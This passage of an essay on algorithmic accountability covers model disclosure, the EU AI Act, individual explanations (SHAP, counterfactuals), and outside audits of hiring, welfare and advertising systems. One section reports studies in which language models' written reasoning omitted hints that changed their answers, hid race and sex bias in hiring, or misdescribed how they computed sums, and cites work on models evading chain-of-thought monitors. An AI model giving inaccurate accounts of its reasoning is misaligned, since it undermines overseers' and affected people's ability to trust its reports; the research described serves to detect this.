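The other documents showed what the model file couldn't. The code included a script to check whether any group was over-represented among the high scorers, which the city confirmed it had not used. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. Mitchell, who led the work on model cards, looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". Age was the most influential input, but the training data included only 52 people under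 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that people could have identified these biases before the city ever used the system, by examining its categories in the light of Dutch welfare history. This is partly right, and it is a good argument for listing inputs in public registers. Anybody who saw sex and language skills on the list would have had grounds for concern. But the list couldn't have told them that poor Dutch mattered far more than sex.

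The journalists couldn't compare error rates between groups or establish whether higher scores reflected more violations, because the records did not include the outcomes of past investigations. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. The journalists also tested only the 2020–2021 model, and the city retrained it every year. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It had already suspended the system in 2021, after its own tests found bias it couldn't remove, so the disclosure came too late to protect anyone from that model.

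One model file and a set of realistic records were enough to measure how much being a woman raised a person's risk score, whereas the effect of a paid badge on a post's rank could not be measured from the 615,000 lines of code that X had published by 2025.

### How much AI developers disclose

Developers of large general-purpose models vary widely in how much they disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each company a point for each of 100 items of information it makes public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 items about the resources that went into a model, 30 about the model itself and 36 about its use. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for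 last with 14.

The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. The researchers rewrote the items and raised the standard for several, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less. They also added four companies, all with low scores, and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Only 30 per cent of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and they may have missed some of it.

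Individual disclosures give better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions lost points. Amazon lost only 2, which could easily be due to the new items, but Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37, and stricter scoring is unlikely to explain all of that.

Some companies with "open" models also scored low on the index. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models' parameters, but they scored 32 and 26 because they disclosed little about how they built the models or how people use them. The score counts what a company discloses, so a company could get a point for describing a bad practice.

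### Objections and replies

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, makes the classic objection that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It is insufficient because a program's behaviour also depends on its inputs and settings, even experts often can't predict from the code what a program will do, and outsiders can't confirm that the published code is the code in use. It is unnecessary because a company could use cryptography to prove that it applied a fixed rule without revealing the rule.

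X's releases largely support the first half of this argument. It is weaker against disclosing a trained model with suitable data, since a tester can then observe the model's behaviour instead of predicting it. As for the second half, a proof that a company followed its rule helps only if the rule was good. Lighthouse Reports found problems that nobody had thought to write a rule about, such as the tiny number of young people in the training data.

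In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford object more broadly that seeing inside a system is different from understanding it, especially when the system includes people and institutions as well as code and keeps changing. A company can also hide the important facts in a mass of material, and disclosure may achieve nothing if nobody has the power to change the system. These are good reasons to ask for the records of use along with the code, and to give somebody the authority to act on them. They are weaker reasons for secrecy, because people who can't see a system are no better able to understand or change it.

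Disclosure also needs readers who can understand it. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue in *Transparent to Whom?* (2019) that there is no algorithmic accountability without a "critical audience". X's January 2026 code release drew a large but uncritical audience. Engadget describes a post, viewed more than 350,000 times, that advised users to "raise the vibrations of X", and quotes a computer scientist who said such conclusions can't possibly follow from the code. In Rotterdam, by contrast, a team of reporters spent months on the material and asked ten outside experts to review their design and methods.

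AI is enabling more people to analyse complex code. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to trace references through X's code, then checked every claim by hand. Two researchers can now do work that once needed a team of engineers, so the shortage of experts is a weaker objection to disclosure than it was in 2019.

Another worry, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* raised about the 2023 release, is that disclosure helps people game the system. How serious this is depends on what the system measures. If the hiring tool rewards a specialist qualification, a nurse who earns one to raise her score also becomes a better candidate. If it rewards the word "compassionate", any applicant can add the word, and disclosure would ruin the tool, although the hospital should probably want to know about that weakness. Nobody can change their age, which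 was the most influential input in Rotterdam. Spam and abuse filters are the hardest case, because a spammer who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. A platform can reasonably keep such thresholds from the public, provided someone independent can examine them.

Trade secrets matter more to some companies than to others. A rival that copied X's weights would still lack its users and their data. A small company whose only product is a scoring model has much more to lose, since publishing the parameters would let rivals copy it. It could instead show the model to an auditor or regulator in confidence.

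### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act mostly takes this confidential route. It treats hiring tools as "high-risk", along with other systems such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for welfare. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the developer must compile technical documentation, which it must then keep up to date. The documentation covers the system's purpose and design choices, the data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight. Authorities can demand it, but applicants and researchers have no general right to see it. The developer must also design the system to record events automatically, and the deployer must keep those logs for at least six months. The public gets a much shorter entry in an EU database.

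Developers of general-purpose models must also document how they trained and tested a model. They must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request and provide a version to companies that build on the model. Developers of most open-source models are exempt from both requirements, but they must still publish the summary of training data. The timetable is the same as for that summary.

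The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to start them on 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and toys. On that timetable, the developer of the hospital's tool has another year before it must have a technical file for anyone to inspect.

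## The case for explaining individual decisions

A technical file that only regulators can read is of little use to an applicant who wants to know why a bank turned her down. Even if the bank published its code and data, she would have to work out her own case from material meant for specialists. Advocates of explanation want the bank to give her the reasons. If it wrongly counted a payment as missed, she can contest the refusal. If the facts are right, she can find out what to change before she applies again, or decide that it isn't worth trying.

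*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues that consumers can't challenge a decision they have no insight into, even if it is discriminatory or wrong. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on what she calls "informed self-advocacy". According to Nannini's summary in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, she argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests in institutions they didn't choose to be subject to.

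### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a nurse earns €37,000 a year, has been in her job for four years and has missed one payment on an earlier loan. She asks a bank for a new loan, and it refuses. What the bank can tell her depends partly on the kind of model it uses.

If the model is a simple scorecard, the bank can show her the weights:

score = income in thousands of euros + 2 × years in current job − 8 × missed payments

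The nurse's score is 37 + 8 − 8 = 37, and the pass mark is 40. Lenders usually produce a scorecard like this by fitting a formula to past loans and rounding the resulting weights, which reflect how strongly each factor was associated with repayment. The explanation is exact because the weights are the model, and she can check each input and redo the sum.

However, the weights alone don't determine which factor was the main reason, because that depends on whom the bank compares the nurse with, and different comparisons can give different true answers. Suppose applicants who only just pass average 34 points for income, 10 for years in the job and −4 for missed payments. The nurse is 3 points ahead of them on income, 2 behind on years and 4 behind on missed payments, so the missed payment is the main reason. Now suppose the bank compares her with all applicants, and their averages are 45, 12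 and −4. She is 8 points behind them on income and 4 behind on each of the other factors, so her income is the main reason.

A large model, such as a neural network, has no short list of weights to disclose. Suppose it estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, the bank accepts anyone at 0.80 or above, and the nurse gets 0.70. A feature attribution divides the difference between her result and a reference applicant's among the inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed the best-known method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The software runs the model on applications that mix the two applicants' inputs. Here the reference applicant, like the nurse, has been in the job for four years, so only two inputs differ.

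| Income | Missed payments | Estimated probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| €45,000 (reference) | 0 (reference) | 0.90 |
| €37,000 (nurse) | 0 (reference) | 0.84 |
| €45,000 (reference) | 1 (nurse) | 0.86 |
| €37,000 (nurse) | 1 (nurse) | 0.70 |

The attribution has to account for a drop of 0.20. Switching to the nurse's income takes off 0.06 if it is done first, and adding the missed payment then takes off another 0.14. In the other order, the missed payment takes off 0.04 and the income 0.16. SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders, and this average is known in game theory as the Shapley value. Income therefore gets (0.06 + 0.16)/2 = 0.11 and the missed payment gets (0.14 + 0.04)/2 = 0.09. With 20 inputs there are over two quintillion orders, so the software samples some of them or uses a shortcut.

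The nurse would probably most like to know that the bank would have accepted her with either the higher income or no missed payment. The table shows this, but she can't work it out from 0.11 and 0.09 alone. The two numbers also depend on the reference applicant. If that person earned €37,000 too, income would get zero and the missed payment would get the whole remaining drop of 0.14. And some mixtures describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, for whom the model's estimates mean very little.

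A counterfactual explanation is a statement like "with €3,000 more in income you would have been accepted". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Given the nurse's application x, the software looks for the most similar application x′ that the model would accept:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.80

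The distance has to combine euros with years, so the software divides each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. If the model's estimate for the nurse reaches 0.80 at an income of €40,000, and no other change that small would achieve this, she gets the sentence about €3,000. The software only needs to submit applications and see the results.

She can act on that sentence, but there are usually several true counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which to tell her. It also holds only if everything else stays the same, a weakness that Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan discuss in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Under the scorecard, too, a €3,000 raise would get the nurse to 40. But if she gets the raise by moving to another hospital, her years in the current job go back to zero and her score becomes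 40 + 0 − 8 = 32, which is worse than before. The sentence also doesn't guarantee approval, since the bank may raise its pass mark or retrain its model before she reapplies.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagreed for years about what this meant. In Nannini's account, Selbst and Powles were among those who read it as a right to an explanation, while Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi saw only a right to information about how the system works in general.

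In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in favour of the first group. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her showed that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

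The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. They suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual. The company would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had sent her. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

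The ruling does more to make explanations readable than to make them checkable. An expert appointed by the Vienna court that referred the case had wanted the woman to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify what the company told her. She can't verify a counterfactual without access to the model, and a regulator could do it for her only if the case reaches one.

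This right covers decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Nannini notes that the same court had already ruled, in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, that calculating a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A nurse would probably have the right if her application fell below the hospital's cut-off and nobody read it, but probably not if a recruiter read it before rejecting her, unless the recruiter mostly followed the score.

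Article 86 of the AI Act could help her. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people have a right to get "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer about the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and it applies even if a human made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

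It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Act's high-risk duties but not Article 86 itself. However, it also delayed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. So a private bank that keeps using an old model without significant design changes might not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86 for years.

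### Adverse action notices in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires those reasons to be specific, and "failed to achieve a qualifying score" isn't enough, according to the text quoted in a bankers' forum thread, *reg b adverse action*. The official commentary from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but sets no fixed number. Lenders can choose those reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants, so the nurse's bank could cite either her missed payment or her income. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it could simply list "length of employment".

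Under President Biden, the CFPB took a strict view of complex models. Its *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm makes those reasons hard to identify. A second CFPB circular (2023) said the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used. The agency has since withdrawn both the 2022 circular (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the 2023 one (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*). Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the regulation, but lenders now have less guidance on whether, say, an approximate SHAP attribution is accurate enough to put in a notice.

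### When the stated reason is false

All these laws assume that the reasons have something to do with how the system reached its decision. TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a particular video show that they may not. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated accounts and compared TikTok's reasons with the details of each video and the account's activity. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to that account. TikTok also always included generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which may well be true but aren't specific to the user.

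The researchers could prove that the reason was false because they controlled the account. They couldn't tell what really led TikTok to recommend those videos, and the fault may be in the software that writes the reasons rather than in the ranking. Most people who receive an explanation are less able to check it. A refused borrower knows whether she missed a payment, but not whether it affected the decision. Auditors may not know either. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites the TikTok finding as a warning that an audit becomes circular if it relies on the platform's own explanations to judge its compliance with the law.

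A dishonest developer can also fool the standard attribution methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone when given a real defendant's record. When given one of the artificial mixtures that attribution software generates, it used a harmless input instead, and the attributions often pointed to that input rather than race. Attributions can mislead even when the developer is honest. Nannini cites Panigutti and others, who found that explanation methods can be unstable, that there is no standard way to evaluate them, and that explanations may make people rely too much on a system's suggestions.

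### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks it is a mistake to use a model that needs a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of them.

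Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that readable models are often almost as accurate as others on tables of meaningful facts, such as incomes and payment histories, once the developer has prepared the data well. Her best-known example predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors, and otherwise predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. Rudin expects such results more generally because many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable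 model exists.

This seems right for the nurse's loan, which depends on a few meaningful inputs. It is harder to apply to images, speech or free text. A single pixel of an X-ray has no meaning on its own, so its weight would explain little, and a scorecard can't take the text of a CV as input. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that justify a label by showing similar parts of training images, but these are still neural networks, and people may disagree about what makes the parts similar. A compromise for the hiring tool would be to have a complex model extract a few facts from each CV, such as years of ward experience, and then to score those facts with a published scorecard. The model would sometimes extract a fact wrongly, but a nurse could see that it had recorded two years instead of five.

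A readable model can still be bad, but anyone can see that the three rules treat young men more harshly than young women, and people can then argue about whether that is acceptable.

### Reasons that language models give

An employer can now use a language model to read a CV, recommend whether to interview the applicant and write out reasons for the recommendation. Those reasons read like a recruiter's explanation, so people may treat them as one. Several studies from 2025 tested whether such reasons match what drives the model's answers.

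In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

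In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran a similar test on hiring. They gave several models CVs that differed only in signs of the applicant's race or sex, along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black over white and female over male candidates, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this.

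Both studies infer the real cause from changes in the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the computation itself. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school, instead of the process the researchers had found.

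Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date. Written reasoning can also be more informative than these results suggest. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models have much more trouble hiding what they are doing when a task is too hard to complete without writing out the steps. But a model can probably accept or reject a CV without writing out any steps, so an employer has little reason to trust its account of why it rejected someone.

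Human recruiters give false reasons too, sometimes without knowing it. Jongepier and Keymolen, whom Nannini also discusses, argue that people and machines should face the same demand for reasons, because what matters is whether the decision is justified. This is a fair objection to holding software to a special standard. But software is easier to check in one respect, because a tester can give a model the same CV a thousand times and change only the name.

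### True reasons and unfair patterns

A bank can explain every refusal truthfully and still treat one group worse than another without any applicant noticing. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and the bank refuses 20 of the men and 40 of the women. It sends all 60 a letter saying, truthfully, that they haven't been in their current jobs long enough. Each of them can check this and knows what to do about it, but none of them can tell from their own letter that the bank refuses women twice as often as men.

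Counterfactuals are especially unlikely to expose such a pattern. Developers often restrict the search to things that an applicant can change, because advice to change anything else would be useless. Even if the model used sex directly, a woman's letter might mention only her income. To find the pattern, somebody would have to collect the bank's decisions on many applicants and record which of them were women.

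## The case for testing systems from outside

An outsider could test a bank's automated system by sending it several hundred applications and counting the refusals. Advocates of outside testing think this is the best way to learn about such a system, because its behaviour is what affects people. A hospital's hiring system might deny a nurse an interview because of the training data, the model or a cut-off that somebody at the hospital typed in, and a test of the whole pipeline can detect the harm in each case. The tester doesn't need the developer's permission or have to trust its documents.

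Outsiders detected bias in an early algorithm by looking at its results. American Airlines and IBM built SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents came to use for booking flights on most airlines. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes how American's staff noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and adjusted the ranking to favour American's own flights. Agents and competitors saw that the top result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and in 1984 US regulators required the operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

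### Pairs that differ in one detail

The basic method was in use before anyone applied it to software. Economists at the US housing department developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In one version, hired testers of different races ask about the same flat. No two testers differ only in race, so researchers also send written applications, which they can make identical except for one detail. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) cites the best-known example, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts with fictitious CVs. CVs with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

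The same design works well on a hiring tool. An employer might notice two CVs that are identical except for the names Daniel and Danielle, but a scoring model usually treats each application separately. If the tool always gives the same CV the same score, any difference between the two scores must come from the name.

A pair can't reveal everything that counts against women, though. If the tool marks down career breaks, and more women than men have taken one, Daniel and Danielle lose the same number of points for the same break. The auditor finds no difference, although the tool selects fewer women. Names are also an imperfect signal, since they can suggest class or age as well as race.

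In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues applied this idea to language models by assigning names at random to about 361,000 CVs and having five models, including GPT-4o, score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. These differences changed a candidate's chance of selection at a given cut-off by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found larger gaps, which favoured Black candidates. The results evidently depend on the model and its instructions. Both teams wrote their own instructions, so neither measured how any particular employer's system affects its applicants.

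### Testing systems that adapt to the user

The output of a social media feed or a job site depends on the user's history as well as the latest request, so auditors need other test designs.

| Design | What the auditor controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Everything in the input except one detail | Other differences that usually go with that detail |
| Scraping | Which pages or searches a program requests | What logged-in users see, and often the cause of a difference |
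| Simulated users ("sock puppets") | The account's profile and behaviour | The long and varied histories of real users |
| Donated data | Almost nothing | Causes, and the experience of people who don't volunteer |
| Crowdsourced testing | The task that each human tester performs | Effects too small to see among a limited number of testers |

Scraping means using a program to request many pages and save the results. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix's category pages one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) recommends the method for descriptive findings, such as the proportion of search results that contain a given term. Some platforms offer an interface for programs, which makes collection easier, but they decide what it returns.

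Systematic searches can also reveal discrimination without showing its cause. Latanya Sweeney searched Google for more than 2,000 real people's names. As Metaxa and colleagues recount, the adverts were up to 25 per cent more likely to suggest an arrest record for a Black-sounding name than for a white-sounding one. Advertisers might have targeted the names deliberately, or Google's software might have learned which wording drew more clicks for each name. Sweeney couldn't determine the cause from the adverts, but a job applicant would suffer the same harm either way.

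Simulated users give the auditor more control. A program creates accounts, gives each one a history of searches and clicks, and compares what the platform shows them. Mousavi and colleagues used this method to show that TikTok gave a false reason for its recommendations. In *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020), Asplund, Eslami and colleagues built browsing profiles for particular demographic groups and explained how to verify them. Verification matters because a site that discriminates against women may still treat an account equally if it hasn't inferred that the account belongs to a woman. Simulated accounts can also stand in for people with HIV or very low incomes, who may not want to share their own data. But Solarova and colleagues warn that small choices, such as how long each account stays on the platform, can change an audit's conclusion.

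Collecting data from real users avoids the problem of artificial histories. The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, paid a panel of Americans to install a browser that recorded what Facebook showed them. In Europe, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes, people can also use their GDPR rights to request their data from a company and pass it to researchers. But researchers do not assign these users to groups at random, so if women on the panel see fewer adverts for engineering jobs, the cause could be their sex, their age or the pages they follow. Surveys are worse, because people forget or misreport what they saw.

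Crowdsourced testing restores some control by giving many people the same task, such as running a particular search and saving the results. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, partly because a person whom researchers pay to use a website is less likely to break US computer-access law than a program that does the same thing. They admit this distinction seems absurd. Twitter tried a looser version when it offered rewards for finding bias in its image-cropping software. Participants in an open contest like this can find faults the organisers never thought of, but their findings can't be used to measure how common those faults are.

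### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known outside audit, tested three products that guessed a person's sex from a photograph, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each portrait by sex and skin type, submitted it to the three services and counted the mistakes.

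Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent, but it differed greatly between groups. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in 2018, after the three companies had released new versions, and added two companies that the original audit hadn't named.

| Company | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | The same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
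| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

One possible objection was that the African portraits were of poorer quality. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits separately, since these were about as sharp as the European ones and showed people of many skin types. In this group, Microsoft's system misclassified only darker-skinned women.

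It is harder to establish that publicity caused the improvement. Amazon and Kairos still had high error rates in 2018, which suggests that publicity made the difference, but nobody had measured them in 2017, so they may have improved too. The three named companies also knew which photographs the auditors would probably use. Still, the largest improvements came within about a year and in exactly the group that the audit had highlighted, so the audit very likely contributed. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its feature for guessing a person's sex.

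### Who sees a job advert

Advertising has been one of the most productive areas for outside audits. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, singles out advertising algorithms as discriminatory. An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees the advert, partly by predicting who will respond. The software could show the advert mostly to men without the employer ever knowing.

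Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, tested Facebook's advert delivery by buying adverts themselves. They gave job adverts the same target audience and used Facebook's own reports to see whom each one reached. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while the audience for supermarket cashier adverts was 85 per cent female. They also ran adverts with pictures too faint for people to see but which software could detect. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's automated reading of the pictures must have contributed, regardless of what users later clicked on.

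Facebook could be showing some job adverts to fewer women because fewer women are qualified for those jobs. To test this, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) paired adverts for jobs with about the same qualifications in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. For example, they advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Instacart advert to a larger share of women, a difference that qualifications can't explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

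Campaigners took similar evidence to equality bodies. Global Witness, a non-profit, bought job adverts on Facebook in several countries without targeting either sex. In its 2021 British test, 96 per cent of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, and 95 per cent of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. After complaints based on its Dutch and French tests, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex. France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion that October, calling it indirect discrimination. Neither body is a court or can force Meta, Facebook's owner, to comply. But the rulings support outside testing, because the complainants didn't need to know how the algorithm worked. Under EU equality law, facts that suggest discrimination shift the burden of proof to the other side.

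### How many applications an auditor needs

In the hospital example, the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a gap of 0.1. Another 200 applicants would probably give a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much the figure varies by chance:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, here from about −0.04 to 0.24. If an auditor calculated such an interval in every audit, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true gap. The results are compatible with a tool that slightly favours women or one that favours men by more than 20 percentage points. The interval for the impact ratio of 0.8 is also wide, from about 0.59 to 1.09.

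Before starting, the auditor can work out how many applicants would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.1² ≈ 385 per group

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,560 people per group, and detecting a gap of 0.02, about the size of the effect An and colleagues found, takes about 9,800. Few hospitals will ever get applications from even 385 male nurses.

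Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose the auditor submits 100 CVs twice, once with each name, and 12 pass only as Daniel while 2 pass only as Danielle. The gap is again 0.1, but the other 86 CVs had the same result under both names, so differences between CVs no longer add noise. The standard error falls to about 0.036 and the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17, which excludes zero. The auditor has detected bias with only 100 CVs, but has measured just the effect of the name, not the gap among real applicants.

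### Stopping early and choosing better questions

If a tool is badly biased, an auditor may have enough evidence long before finishing a planned sample. Checking an ordinary test after every application would produce too many false alarms, because the auditor gets many chances to be misled by luck. Sequential tests are for this situation. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested whether the gap in selection rates exceeded a tolerance of 0.05. After each query, their method does the following:

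1. It finds the pair of selection rates that best fits the results so far, among pairs more than 0.05 apart.
2. It finds the best-fitting pair among those no more than 0.05 apart.
3. It divides the probability of the results under the pair from step 1 by their probability under the pair from step 2.
4. It reports a violation if this ratio reaches 16, reports compliance if it falls to about 0.21, and otherwise asks for another query, up to a maximum of 4,000.

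The hospital's results give a ratio of only about 1.3, so the auditor would have to continue. At the same selection rates, the ratio would reach 16 after roughly 1,100 applicants per group.

The test saves more queries when the gap is large. For two models with gaps of about 0.17, it needed 191 and 215 queries on average and reached the right answer in all 20 runs. For two with gaps of about 0.09, it needed about 2,350 and 2,410, and between 25 and 30 per cent of runs ended without an answer. Access to the models' raw scores as well as their decisions roughly halved the number of queries for the large gaps. Comparing these numbers with 4,000 somewhat overstates the savings, because 4,000 is the whole query budget. A fixed test designed to detect a gap as large as 0.17 would also have needed only a few hundred people per group. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the stopping points as working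 values and do not prove that they keep errors below a set rate.

An auditor can also save queries by choosing inputs likely to be informative. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) used the AUC to measure how well a system ranks people. If the people are applicants, the AUC is the probability that the system scores a randomly chosen suitable applicant above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. The auditor wants to estimate the difference between the AUC for men and the AUC for women.

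Their method first queries a small sample of texts. It then trains two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce the answers received so far, one with the largest gap it can find and one with the smallest. The true gap probably lies between these two values. The method next queries the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, because those answers will narrow the range fastest, and repeats the process.

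The researchers first tested their method on online comments, using a model they had deliberately made biased. The method took 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, while ordinary sampling balanced by group took 5,956. They then asked GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, to guess people's occupations from short biographies, a task related to hiring. For the same accuracy, the method took 340 queries instead of 1,748. At a looser accuracy of 0.05 the saving shrank, with 148 queries instead of 212, and for the first 100 or so queries the method did worse than plain sampling. The GPT-4.1-mini result is the more realistic guide, because the gap was small (about 0.02 to 0.045) and the researchers hadn't put it there. The auditor must also know the right answer and the person's group for every text, and needs a lot of computing power to keep retraining the stand-in models.

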